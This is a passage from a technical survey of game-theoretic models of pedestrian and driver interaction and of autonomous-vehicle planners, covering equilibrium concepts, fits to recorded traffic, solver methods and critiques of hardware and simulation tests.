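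| Nash, "car first" | 100% | 0% | Never |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 1, even | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 1, favouring the car | 95% | Almost 0% | Almost never |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 0.1, even | 8.8% | 8.8% | 77 in 10,000 |
| Two level-1 players | 0% | 0% | Never |
| Two level-2 players | 100% | 100% | Always |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 11% | 11% | 124 in 10,000 |

Mistakes make collisions more common, because people go very rarely in the mixed equilibrium and almost any error makes them go more often. Allowing for mistakes does not remove the problem of equilibrium selection. Zhang and Fricker write that the logit equilibrium is unique, but this is true only when *λ* is low enough. At *λ* = 1, this game has the two equilibria in the table and a third that favours the pedestrian.

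Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy make opposite predictions for a level-2 player. In level-k reasoning, that player expects the other side always to wait, and therefore always goes. In the cognitive hierarchy, the player also expects to meet some level-0 players, who choose at random. The chance that the other side goes is then 20%, far above the 1% at which going stops being worthwhile, so the player waits. Everybody else above level-0 waits for the same reason, so all the collisions come from level-0 players.

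*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) mentions level-k reasoning as a way to approximate human drivers at junctions without signals. Some planners treat other drivers as level-k players.

### A fitted crosswalk

Zhang and Fricker filmed two one-way streets at Purdue University in 2017, where signs told drivers to yield to pedestrians, and coded more than 1,400 interactions. They give this table for an average encounter, with the pedestrian's payoff first:

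| | Driver yields | Driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 2.74, 1.86 | 0, −1.07 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 1.49, 1.86 | 1.49, 7.84 |

This game is also Chicken, with "pedestrian first" and "car first" as the pure equilibria. The driver loses 5.98 by yielding to a pedestrian who would have waited and 8.91 if both go, a ratio of only about 1.5. For the pedestrian, the ratio is about 2.2. These crash penalties are as implausibly low as those from the floor and walking games. One possible reason is that Zhang and Fricker count a conflict whenever a pedestrian crosses and the driver does not yield, and on film most of these moments end with the two passing close together. The fitted penalty therefore measures how much people mind a small gap and is a poor guide to how much they mind being run over.

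In the mixed Nash equilibrium of this table, the pedestrian crosses 67% of the time and the driver yields 54% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium, with *λ* set to 1 as in the fit, the pedestrian crosses 19% of the time and the driver yields 1% of the time.

The second prediction is sensitive to a single payoff. Zhang and Fricker's formula for the payoff from waiting is 1.92 − 0.024 times the pedestrian's distance from the car in feet. At the average distance they report, 76.3 feet, the formula gives 0.09, but their table lists 1.49. With 0.09, the quantal response equilibrium has the pedestrian crossing 91% of the time and the driver yielding 90% of the time, so changing this one payoff by less than the spread between the cells reverses the prediction from "car first" to "pedestrian first".

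### Which model fits drivers best

The main studies differ widely in size and in what they count as success:

| Study | Where | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Czarnecki | One signalled intersection in Waterloo, Canada, filmed by drone | 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, giving 12,526 games | Pure Nash with errors did best of 25 models on most measures |
| Lian and colleagues | Two signalled intersections in Florida, filmed by drone | 819 frames from 132 minutes of data | Predicted about 79% of accelerations |
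| Mah'd Alsaleh | Three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York | Cyclists and pedestrians tracked on video | Modelling both road users as players predicted significantly better than modelling one |
| Ezzati Amini, Abouelela and colleagues (2024) | A shared space in Hamburg and a mid-block crossing in Surat, India | Pedestrians meeting cars in Hamburg, and two- and three-wheelers in Surat | "Satisfactory" performance, given how unpredictable road users were |

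In the broadest test, Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a game around every turning vehicle once a second and compared the vehicle's actual manoeuvre with the predictions of 25 models. In one group of models, drivers ignored other people's reasoning. An optimist picked the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome, which in the crossing game means always going, and a pessimist picked the one with the least bad worst case, which means always yielding. A second group mixed such drivers with level-1 drivers, who respond to them. The third group assumed that drivers play a pure Nash equilibrium but make errors, and that errors with larger losses are rarer.

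The Nash models with errors generally fitted the data best and best predicted the quarter of it that Sarkar and Czarnecki had held back. This result is more favourable to Nash models than that of the Leeds simulator study, where Kalantari and colleagues tested only the mixed equilibrium, without an error term. But the advantage depended on detail at the lower level. It was largest when each driver considered the extreme paths another vehicle might take as well as its most likely one. When drivers considered only one path per manoeuvre, the Nash model predicted worst of all 25 models.

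The scoring also favored Nash, because when a game has several equilibria, Sarkar and Czarnecki measure a driver's error from whichever one is nearest to what the driver did. In a game of Chicken, each driver goes in one pure equilibrium and yields in the other, so neither action counts as an error. The model then gives each action a probability of one half, which doesn't help a planner predict who will go. This scoring improves Nash's results on the two measures based on errors, and to a lesser extent on the test with held-back data. The size of the effect depends on how many of the 12,526 games had more than one equilibrium.

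The situation affected the results more than the choice of model did. Drivers who were in the middle of a right turn or facing a red or amber light behaved much more as predicted, probably because they had little left to decide. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

Lian and colleagues' score of 79% is harder to judge. They counted individual frames, recorded at 30 a second, so the 819 frames could come from only a few encounters, and frames from one encounter could fall in both the training and the test data. They also kept whichever version of the model scored highest on the test data, which inflates the score. An earlier model of the same manoeuvre, with only two choices for each driver, reached 82.1%. The fair benchmark would be the score of a model that always predicts the most common acceleration.

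Quantal response was compared with Nash only in simulation, not on the recorded drivers. Over 1,000 random meetings, pairs of vehicles following the quantal response model took 9.1 seconds on average to both reach their destinations and had 19 collisions. Pairs following a pure Nash equilibrium took 10.2 seconds and had 23 collisions. With its untrained starting parameters, the quantal response model took 9.2 seconds and had 15 collisions, so fitting the parameters to real drivers barely changed speed and did not improve safety. The shorter simulated times are not evidence that people drive as the quantal response model predicts.

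*Do road users play Nash Equilibrium?* (Alsaleh and Sayed, 2022) compares Nash equilibrium with a logistic stochastic equilibrium, a close relative of quantal response, as models of how cyclists and pedestrians interact. Alsaleh's thesis used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the rewards, so if one model performs better, the reason could be either its equilibrium concept or the rewards estimated for it.

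Matching the total number of cooperative choices is weak evidence that a model can predict what individual vehicles do. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) fits a quantal response model to lane changes involving automated and human-driven vehicles. The model predicts 1,342 cooperative choices among the vehicles that changed lanes, compared with 1,347 observed, and 633 among the others, compared with 631 observed. A model that gave every vehicle its group's average probability of cooperating would match those totals too. Cross-validation, which the study also used, is a better test of whether the model predicts which vehicles cooperate.

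### Who moves first

Most of these studies use simultaneous games, but Ezzati Amini chose a leader–follower game. In one of her examples, a two-wheeler leads and the pedestrian responds.

Li and colleagues tried to measure directly the order in which vehicles acted. Their six datasets gave 11,879 interactions between vehicles, including 2,270 in which the paths crossed or met from different directions. For each vehicle, they found the moment when its speed first departed from what the road alone would require. If these moments were within 0.4 seconds of each other, they called the interaction concurrent.

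Between 34% and 55% of the crossing conflicts were concurrent, depending on the dataset, and a similar share were sequential, meaning one vehicle changed first. In 83% to 96% of the sequential crossing conflicts, the two vehicles did not keep swapping the lead. Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader–follower games each describe part of traffic.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 0.4-second cutoff. A driver who brakes 0.6 seconds after another car slows may have decided to brake before noticing it, and Li and colleagues would then be counting a simultaneous choice as a sequential one. Moving first also did not reliably produce a reaction. The second vehicle made a new change after the first one's in only about 41% of the cases they could assess, and in the rest it had already begun to change. Li and colleagues warn that timing alone does not reveal drivers' payoffs or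 which equilibrium the drivers play.

### The identification problem

Researchers can observe road users' choices in recorded traffic, but not the payoffs behind them or how precisely people respond to those payoffs. Many quantities in these games are not identified, meaning that no amount of such data would determine them.

The simplest failure arises because *λ* and the payoffs appear in the logit formula only as a product, so doubling every payoff and halving *λ* predicts exactly the same behaviour. A driver who responds sharply to small differences may therefore be more precise or have more at stake. The lane-changing study reports higher rationality for the vehicles that did not change lanes than for those that did, but the gap could also reflect higher stakes. *EvoQRE* (2026), which builds a traffic simulator on quantal response, represents cautious, aggressive and distracted drivers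 with high, medium and low *λ*, but an aggressive driver could just as well be a precise one with a low crash cost.

Flexible payoffs cause a deeper failure. Suppose film of a crossing shows that pedestrians go 60% of the time and drivers 30%, and that each loses 3 seconds by yielding. These crash costs reproduce both figures exactly:

| Assumed model | Pedestrian's crash cost | Driver's crash cost |
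|---|---|---|
| Nash, mixed | 10 s | 5 s |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 1 | 8.6 s | 6.4 s |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 0.1 | −3.5 s | 19 s |

Film from that crossing could not distinguish the first two rows, however much was recorded. The data do not rule out the third row either, but we can reject it because it implies that pedestrians enjoy being hit, which contradicts common sense about payoffs.

Studies range between fixing the payoffs in advance and fitting them freely to the data. Sarkar and Czarnecki fixed theirs in advance, so the data could contradict their models. But a wrong guess about the weights would then look like human error, and they note that behaviour is an error only relative to a particular payoff structure. A driver who depends on their car for a living may value safety differently from someone who owns several cars. Sarkar and Czarnecki suggest learning the weights from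 the data in future work, which would correct a wrong guess but make the equilibrium harder to test.

Lian and colleagues went to the other extreme. They let the weights on safety, efficiency and traffic rules vary across all 15 cells of the table for each driver, and let *λ* vary with distance from the conflict point. They fitted the resulting 60 free weights to about 570 frames. The payoff for obeying the rules is a constant, 0.5 for the turning driver and 1 for the oncoming one. It would drop out if the weights were fixed, because it would add the same amount to every action. Since the weights change from cell to cell, it works as an adjustable bonus for particular combinations of moves, which makes the table flexible enough to fit almost any equilibrium.

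Better tests use a change that affects only one side's payoffs. For example, pedestrians near a station mind waiting more just before a train leaves, while passing drivers' costs stay the same. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, pedestrians should then cross no more often than before, but drivers should hold their speed more often. If pedestrians do cross more often, no choice of crash cost can make that equilibrium fit the data, as long as the researchers use the same crash costs at both times. Another hard test is predicting behaviour at a new site without refitting, which all five of the Leeds models failed.

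Some of the behavior that these models classify as error may have a physical cause. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, argue that existing models, including game-theoretic ones, tend to overlook the limits of human senses and movement. In recorded video, a pedestrian who misjudges a car's speed and responds optimally to that misjudged speed looks the same as one who judges the speed correctly but chooses badly. A planner would ideally treat the two differently, because slowing earlier and more obviously could help the first.

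### What the cameras miss

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no collisions, so they provide little evidence of how much people would give up to avoid one. Even 10,000 independent meetings without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3 in 10,000. The single game's mixed equilibrium predicts a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 whether the crash cost is 300 seconds or 3 million, so that many meetings could not distinguish between the two costs. They could reject the rate of 45 in 10,000 that Sequential Chicken predicts when play starts from sixteen squares with a crash cost of 100 turns.

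Near misses are more common than collisions and more informative. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. But something went wrong in every near miss, so payoffs estimated from them alone may not describe ordinary crossings.

The methods for finding conflicts also leave out encounters that were settled before a conflict became visible. A pedestrian who sees a fast car and stops well before the kerb never appears on a collision course, and Li and colleagues' filter drops any pair in which neither vehicle changed speed noticeably. These are the encounters in which a credible threat would have worked, so a dataset of visible conflicts probably understates how often road users yield.

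Recordings also don't show people's intentions, such as whether someone standing at the kerb is waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) uses videos that the New York City transport department supplied in low resolution to protect road users' privacy, so glances and small hand signals are hard to see. Automated cars face a similar limit on the road. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues note that these cars have to infer other people's goals from how those people move and from the traffic rules.

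Most of the footage shows people interacting with human drivers. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026), an exception, reports that pedestrians were less likely to speed up when the relative speed was high, and more likely to when the vehicle was growing quickly in their field of view. Results like these describe how pedestrians respond to movement, but do not show whether they had noticed that the vehicle was automated or what they expected it to do.

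A game-playing car would try to change those beliefs. Ezzati Amini warns, as Millard-Ball did, that pedestrians may take more risks around vehicles they expect always to yield. Recordings of today's drivers give a model no information about this, because those drivers never followed a policy of always yielding. Rahmani and colleagues write that earlier surveys of traffic simulation neglected several requirements, including that a model still hold when a vehicle does something new. *EvoQRE*, which is evaluated on recorded data and learned simulators, calls trials with real automated vehicles and human drivers essential.

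## Planners tested in simulation and on vehicle hardware

A real car's planner has to output a smooth acceleration, and sometimes a new path, many times a second. The crossing game only lets each road user choose SLOW or FAST, so engineers have extended it in two steps. In the first, each road user picks one acceleration from a list. In the second, each picks a whole trajectory.

### One acceleration at a time

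In September 2026, Kataria, Yan and Liu, in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), tested the first kind of planner on two one-tenth-scale cars whose paths crossed at a junction. "Hardware in the loop" means that the software ran on the cars' own computers, with real sensors and motors. A hundred times a second, the controller follows these steps:

1. It estimates each car's speed and distance from the junction.
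2. It takes every pair of accelerations on the list, one for each car, and predicts the next 1.5 seconds as if both cars kept to them.
3. It scores each pair and chooses one.
4. It applies its own half of the chosen pair and starts again.

This is receding-horizon control, in which the car plans ahead but carries out only the first moment of each plan. The cost to car *i*, summed over the predicted steps, is

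*J*ᵢ = Σ [ *θ*₁((*v*ᵢ − *v*\*)/*v*\*)² + *θ*₂*a*ᵢ² + *θ*₃(tanh(*β*(*D* − *r*)) + 1) ].

Here *v*\* is the desired speed, *a*ᵢ the acceleration, *r* the distance between the cars and *D* the safety distance. The last term is close to 0 when the cars are well apart and close to 2 when they are too near. The weights *θ* set how much delay a car accepts to avoid a collision, as the ratio of delay cost to crash cost did in the single game.

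A 1.5-second forecast suits model cars that move at 0.4 metres per second. The full-size car in the running example covers 15 metres in that time, so its forecast would first include the conflict when the car had only about enough room left to stop.

Kataria and colleagues compared a Nash controller with a leader–follower controller, in which the experimenters set each car's role by a switch:

| Scenario | Simulation | Model cars |
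|---|---|---|
| Nash, level start | Both wait | Both wait |
| Nash, one car faster or nearer | One passes first | One passes first |
| One leader, one follower, level start | Leader passes first | Leader passes first |
| Two leaders | One yields, according to the paper | Collision |
| Two followers | Not run | Both wait |
| Nash, other car brakes unexpectedly | Car revises its decision | Car stays stopped |

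Kataria and colleagues attribute the standstill in the first row to the symmetric costs. Their published procedure suggests a more specific cause, which is how the Nash controller breaks ties. The controller chooses the pair of accelerations with the lowest combined score, and when "I wait, you go" and "I go, you wait" tie, it keeps whichever it checks first. Both cars run the same code and check their own accelerations in the same order. If that order starts with braking, both cars choose to wait, whereas both would go if it started with accelerating.

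In the two-leader simulation, the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, so the cars must have overlapped. The simulation seems to have contained the same collision as the hardware test, without a check that would have reported it. Kataria and colleagues instead report that the simulated car yielded, and they blame noisy sensing for the collision between the real cars.

In the last row, the Nash car stayed stopped in front of a car that had braked, while a car assigned the leader's role drove on. The paper gives one outcome for each hardware scenario and no collision rates. The slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds, well within the 10 available.

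Leader–follower planners also differ in how cautious the leader is. When the follower has two equally good replies, the leader in Kataria and colleagues' planner assumes the follower will choose the one that is better for the leader. *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which applies both Nash and leader–follower games to lane changes, has the leader assume the worse one, a safer assumption with an unfamiliar driver.

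### Why potential games always have a pure equilibrium

The Nash controller can look for the lowest score because its costs form a potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ of all players' actions changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone switches action. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a potential game from ordinary driving costs. Each player's cost must consist of a part that depends only on the player's own actions, such as keeping to a desired speed, and a part for each other road user that is the same for both members of the pair, such as a collision penalty.

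The single crossing game fits this pattern when both players have a delay of 3 seconds and a crash cost of 300. Φ is the sum of the delays plus one shared crash penalty:

| Value of Φ | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 300 | 3 |
| **Car yields** | 3 | 6 |

If the pedestrian goes, for example, the car saves 297 seconds by yielding, and Φ also falls by 297.

With a finite number of actions, some cell must have the lowest Φ. That cell is a pure Nash equilibrium, because if a player could reduce its cost by leaving it, Φ would fall below its lowest value. Players who take turns switching to a better action must eventually stop, since every switch lowers Φ. Some other games have no pure equilibrium. For example, if one player gains by matching the other's action and the other gains by differing, they will keep switching forever.

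The guarantee is that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't determine which one is chosen, because "car first" and "pedestrian first" tie at 3. Liu and colleagues add a small random amount to the costs so that identical vehicles don't get stuck. This helps two separate cars only if both break the tie in favour of the same equilibrium. A planner that minimises Φ also never plays the mixed equilibrium, which the threat in Sequential Chicken depends on.

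The shared crash penalty is a poor description of a car and a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's crash cost is 3,000 seconds and the car's is 300, a designer can make them equal by dividing all the pedestrian's costs by ten, which does not change the pedestrian's best choice. But this also shrinks the pedestrian's delay to 0.3. Φ is then 0.3 when the pedestrian yields and 3 when the car does, so the planner sends the car first. Like fictitious play, it favours the player with the lower original crash cost.

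### Planning whole trajectories

A constant acceleration cannot describe a driver who slows down, sees the way clear and speeds up again. In a trajectory game, player *i* chooses a sequence of controls *u*ᵢ, one for each time step *k*, to solve this problem:

minimise *J*ᵢ = Σₖ *ℓ*ᵢ(*x*ₖ, *u*ᵢ,ₖ)

subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*₁,ₖ, *u*₂,ₖ) and distance(*p*₁,ₖ, *p*₂,ₖ) ≥ *D* at every step.

The state *x* holds both players' positions and speeds, *ℓ*ᵢ is the cost of one step to player *i*, and *f* describes how the vehicles move. The players share the last condition, which keeps their positions *p* at least *D* apart. Three kinds of equilibrium can solve the game:

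- In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player commits to a sequence of controls, and neither can lower its cost by changing its own sequence while the other's stays fixed.
- In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player commits to a rule that gives a control for every state and time. Neither can do better with another rule, from any state that might arise.
- In a generalised Nash equilibrium, one player's plan limits which plans the other may choose, here through the no-collision condition. Each player's plan is the best of those that the other's plan leaves open. The players' plans can be either sequences or rules.

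Sequential Chicken has a feedback solution, because backward induction gives a move for every pair of squares. Most trajectory planners instead compute open-loop solutions, which are much easier to find, and solve the game again several times a second. The car can then react to surprises, but each plan treats the other road user's path as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that speeding up now will make a pedestrian slow down later. Drivers rely on this effect when they hold their speed to discourage someone from stepping out.

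The running example shows the effect of the shared condition. Suppose the pedestrian reaches the car's strip of road after four seconds and takes 1.4 seconds to cross it, and the car takes half a second to drive past. If the pedestrian keeps walking, the car must arrive at least 1.4 seconds late. If the car holds its speed, the pedestrian must arrive at least half a second late. Both outcomes are generalised equilibria. A planner that minimised total delay would send the car first, unless its designers valued a second of the pedestrian's time at nearly three times a second of the passenger's.

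There are also many equilibria in between. The car could speed up to arrive 0.2 seconds early while the pedestrian arrives 0.3 seconds late, and neither could then adjust less without a collision. Any other split of the half second is also an equilibrium. A shared constraint makes equilibrium selection harder because the players have to agree on how much each adjusts as well as on who goes first.

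Sequential Chicken treats a collision as a very bad but possible result, whereas here neither player may choose a plan that leads to one, so neither can threaten to collide. The car's plan depends on the other road user respecting the same condition.

### Iterative best response

The most direct way to find an equilibrium is to let the players take turns. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (2026), give a small game that shows how it works. Two vehicles start at the same point on a line, one with a goal at +1 and the other at −1. Each chooses a velocity for a single one-second step. The costs penalise distance from the goal, effort and any departure from a gap of 0.5. Setting the slope of each vehicle's cost to zero gives its best response:

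*v*₁ = (1 + *v*₂)/2 and *v*₂ = (*v*₁ − 1)/2.

If the second vehicle starts with a plan to stand still, the first vehicle's best response is a velocity of 0.5. The second vehicle's best response to that is −0.25, the first then changes to 0.375, and the second to −0.3125. The error shrinks to a quarter of its size in every round, and the velocities converge to ⅓ and −⅓, where neither vehicle gains by changing its velocity alone.

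If the first vehicle acts as a leader and accounts for the second's response, its best velocity is 0.4, and the second chooses −0.3. The leader's cost falls from 0.306 to 0.300 and the follower's rises from 0.306 to 0.330. Rabbani and colleagues warn that software can accidentally compute a leader–follower solution instead of a Nash equilibrium if it calculates how the other vehicle's response will change while optimising its own plan.

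Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), applied iterative best response to motorway traffic in January 2026. Each vehicle has its own desired speed and lane, and vehicles affect one another only through shared safety rules. The planner works as follows:

1. It starts with plans for all the vehicles that avoid collisions.
2. For the first vehicle, it holds the other plans fixed and marks the free stretches of each lane at each moment.
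3. It links the free stretches that the vehicle could reach from one moment to the next, and finds the cheapest route through them.
4. It replaces that vehicle's plan and moves on to the next vehicle.
5. When every vehicle has had a turn, it repeats the round, until the total cost barely changes.

The total cost is the potential function of this game, so an exact best response never raises it. In the main simulation, two vehicles merged from a lane that was ending into a three-lane motorway with four others. The plans settled after two rounds, but computing about nine seconds of driving took 297 seconds on a laptop. In 100 random simulations with four vehicles, the total cost fell in every round. Käfer and colleagues do not report a collision rate. All their vehicles followed the computed plans, so none behaved unexpectedly.

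They also note that the result can depend on the players' starting plans and on the order in which the software updates them. In the crossing game, if both players start by yielding, the player updated first will go and the other will have to wait, so the order of a loop in the program would decide who has priority.

### Solving for all the players together

The alternative is to write down the conditions that hold when every player's plan is optimal and solve them all at once. For a shared constraint *c*(*u*₁, *u*₂) ≤ 0, player *i*'s conditions are

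∇ᵢ*J*ᵢ + *μ*ᵢ∇ᵢ*c* = 0, *μ*ᵢ ≥ 0 and *μ*ᵢ*c* = 0,

where ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to player *i*'s own controls. The multiplier *μ*ᵢ is the price of the constraint to player *i*, meaning how much its cost would fall if the constraint loosened slightly. The price is zero when the vehicles are further apart than they need to be. In the two-vehicle example there is no constraint, and the conditions are just the two best-response equations. Solving them as a pair gives ⅓ and −⅓ in one step, with no rounds.

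Two solvers made this practical for cars. iLQGames (Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) searches for feedback strategies. It starts with a guess at the trajectories, approximates the game near that guess with one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solves the simpler game exactly, and repeats from the new trajectories. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) searches for open-loop solutions with hard constraints. It alternates between adjusting all the players' plans together with a quasi-Newton method, until the gradients are close to zero, and raising the penalty on any constraint the plans still break. It solved a three-vehicle motorway merge three times faster than an earlier method. In the 2021 version, the planner updates more than 60 times a second while merging into crowded traffic, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues say that this reduces the frozen robot problem.

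Both methods look for solutions near their starting guess. A solver that checks only that the slope of each vehicle's cost is zero can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose two vehicles are due to arrive together, and each can shift its arrival by *t*ᵢ seconds at a cost of ½*t*ᵢ² + *K*exp(−(*t*₁ − *t*₂)²/2), where *K* is the penalty for arriving at the same moment. If neither shifts, both slopes are zero because the penalty is at its peak. For any *K* above 1, however, each vehicle could lower its cost by arriving slightly earlier or later, so the point is not an equilibrium. A solver that stopped there would return a plan in which the vehicles collide. A hard constraint against collisions rules out this particular point.

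Rabbani and colleagues compared how often three methods succeed in planning the next half second of a race between two cars. They simulated 1,200 starts with the cars close together on a curved track. The methods were DGSQP, a solver that handles both cars' conditions together; iterative best response; and their own method, which replaces the rival's costs with a neural network trained on 27,067 trajectories.

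| Method | Starts solved | Median time | Slowest 5% took longer than | Solutions that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| Both cars' conditions together | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |
| Learned response | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |

Solving everything together gave the safest plans but failed on more than a third of the starts. None of the methods would be fast enough to replan at every 0.05-second step of the race. The starts were deliberately hard, and ordinary driving would be easier for the solvers.

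### A full-size car and a human driver

Naidja, Rahal and colleagues tested a generalised Nash planner on an automated Renault Zoé (*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, July 2026). On a French test track, the Zoé and a human-driven car approached a junction from opposite directions, and both turned left.

The planner scores each pair of trajectories by adding the most the Zoé could gain by switching alone to the most the human driver could gain by switching alone. The score is zero at an equilibrium, so the planner searches for a low score using particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a pair of trajectories, and in each round it moves partly towards the best pair it has found and partly towards the best pair any particle has found. The calculation took between 20 and 49 milliseconds on average, depending on how many strategies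 the planner considered.

A planner can score zero without having found an equilibrium, because the test covers only a random sample of the possible switches. If 1% of one player's alternatives would be an improvement, a sample of 50 misses all of them 61% of the time, and a sample of 160 misses them all 20% of the time.

The paper describes two encounters. In the first, the human driver had cleared the shared area by the 5.9-second mark, and the Zoé, which had slowed to about 2 metres per second, crossed at 6.8 seconds. In the second, the Zoé slowed to 3.5 metres per second and turned while the other car was still well short of the junction. Naidja and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often the cars came too close. The tests show that the software can drive a real car near a real driver, which few game-theoretic planners have done, but they don't show that the game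 improved the driving. A simple predict-then-act planner might have handled both encounters just as well, since one car was clearly ahead in each.

### Level-k opponents and self-play

Some planners avoid solving for an equilibrium by assuming that other drivers reason a fixed number of steps ahead. In 2018, Li, Oyler and colleagues built a traffic simulator from these "level-k" drivers to test automated-driving software. A planner that uses the same idea on the road has to estimate each person's level from how they move.

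That estimate has to be very reliable. In the single crossing game, a level-1 pedestrian waits and a level-2 pedestrian goes. With a delay of 3 seconds and a crash cost of 300 seconds, the car should go only if it is at least 99% sure that it faces a level-1 pedestrian. Suppose it starts out thinking the two levels equally likely, and every half second it sees a sign of slowing that is three times as likely from a level-1 pedestrian as from a level-2 pedestrian. It then needs five such signs, which take 2.5 seconds. With a crash cost of 3 million seconds, it needs 13 signs, which take 6.5 seconds, longer than the four seconds the car has before it reaches the crossing.

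In self-play, one policy, usually a neural network, controls every vehicle in a simulator and improves by trial and error against copies of itself. If no other policy would do better among those copies, it has reached a symmetric Nash equilibrium without explicitly solving for one, but training is not guaranteed to get there. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple reported a policy trained entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. It averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in their simulator and beat earlier systems on recorded traffic, although it had never trained on human driving.

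Copies of one policy trained together can settle on a convention that nobody else follows, such as the car from the left always going first. This convention selects an equilibrium in the simulator but fails against a human driver with a different habit. In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky reduced this risk by slightly penalising a self-play policy for departing from one trained on human driving.

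### What success against simulated drivers shows

In 2022, Liu and colleagues did experiments that separate the planner's own quality from the cooperation of the drivers around it. For each setting, they ran 5,000 simulations of five vehicles crossing a junction. The test vehicle had a desired speed of 5 metres per second, and the other four either followed the equilibrium or held a constant speed whatever happened.

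| Test vehicle's method | Collisions, others follow equilibrium | Collisions, others hold speed | Average speed in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential game | 0 | 0 | 3.78 and 3.05 m/s |
| Control barrier function | 0 | 2,229 | 5.00 and 4.19 m/s |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 2,403 | 4.57 and 4.89 m/s |

A control barrier function is a safety rule that adjusts the vehicle's speed whenever the vehicle is about to leave a set of safe states. The reinforcement-learning policy trained among drivers who braked if they were further from the conflict point and accelerated if they were nearer.

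All three methods look equally safe against the equilibrium drivers. The control barrier vehicle was also the fastest, averaging its full desired speed. It apparently never had to slow down because the others made room for it. A planner can therefore score perfectly in such a test without being able to avoid other vehicles. When the other vehicles stopped cooperating, both rival methods collided in almost half the crossings. The control barrier vehicle had slowed almost to a stop, averaging 0.72 metres per second, and the others drove into it.

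The potential game performed much better, but its results depended on how the software solved the game. When Liu and colleagues used iterative best response instead of minimising Φ directly, the vehicle had 61 collisions with the constant-speed drivers, probably because the method can stop at a worse equilibrium. When the other vehicles accelerated at random, it had 106 collisions with iterative best response and 14 with direct minimisation. Even zero collisions in 5,000 crossings is compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 10,000, which would be far too high for a real junction.

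The potential-game vehicle slowed down to avoid the constant-speed drivers. Kataria and colleagues' model car also yielded to a car that held its speed, even when the experimenters had made the model car the leader. Yielding like this is safe, but it can lead to the freezing robot problem. The tests could not measure that problem because none of the simulated drivers learned from how the vehicle behaved. None of the tests of equilibrium planners included a pedestrian.

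According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular general-purpose simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed driver never reacts, so a planner that reasonably expects some cooperation can collide with it. A rule-based driver that always brakes in time can make a reckless planner look safe. Test results therefore depend on the choice of simulated driver as well as on the planner.

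### Players, time and payoffs

Solve times range from a fraction of a millisecond to several minutes, mostly because the planners solve problems of very different sizes:

| Planner | Players | What each player chooses | Time for one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria and colleagues, Nash | 2 | One acceleration | 0.21 ms at most |
| Naidja and colleagues | 2 | A path and a speed profile | 20 to 49 ms on average |
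| Liu and colleagues, minimising Φ | 5 | One acceleration | 70 ms on average, 280 ms at most |
| Liu and colleagues, iterative best response | 5 | One acceleration | 240 ms on average, 930 ms at most |
| Käfer and colleagues | 6 | Accelerations and lane changes over nine seconds | 297 s |

Checking every combination of accelerations soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. With seven possible accelerations each, two players have 49 combinations, five have 16,807 and ten have more than 282 million. Iterative best response checks only 35 accelerations per round for five players, but it needs several rounds. In Liu and colleagues' test, its slowest solution took 0.93 seconds, longer than the half second between the vehicle's scheduled decisions.

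A planner can save computing time by treating a junction as a set of two-player games. According to Kataria and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Bateman and colleagues found that a single game with all the players may work better when someone breaks the traffic rules, but takes longer to solve as the number of players grows.

Another way to save time is to stop before the solution is exact. In Liu and Liu's *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026), five simulated vehicles cross a junction and re-solve their game every 0.24 seconds. Each solution starts from the previous one and improves it with two or three steps of Newton's method. The errors are small while the vehicles are far apart, because the game hardly changes between updates. They are largest in the middle of the junction, where the vehicles are closest together and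 the game changes much faster. Liu and Liu report the errors and the computing times but not whether the larger errors led to collisions.

Faster computers will help with both problems, but they cannot supply the other road users' payoffs. The game solvers in Rabbani and colleagues' study were given all of the rival's payoffs, which no car has on the road. Naidja and colleagues scored the human driver's trajectories on safety, comfort and travel time, the same terms they used for the Zoé.

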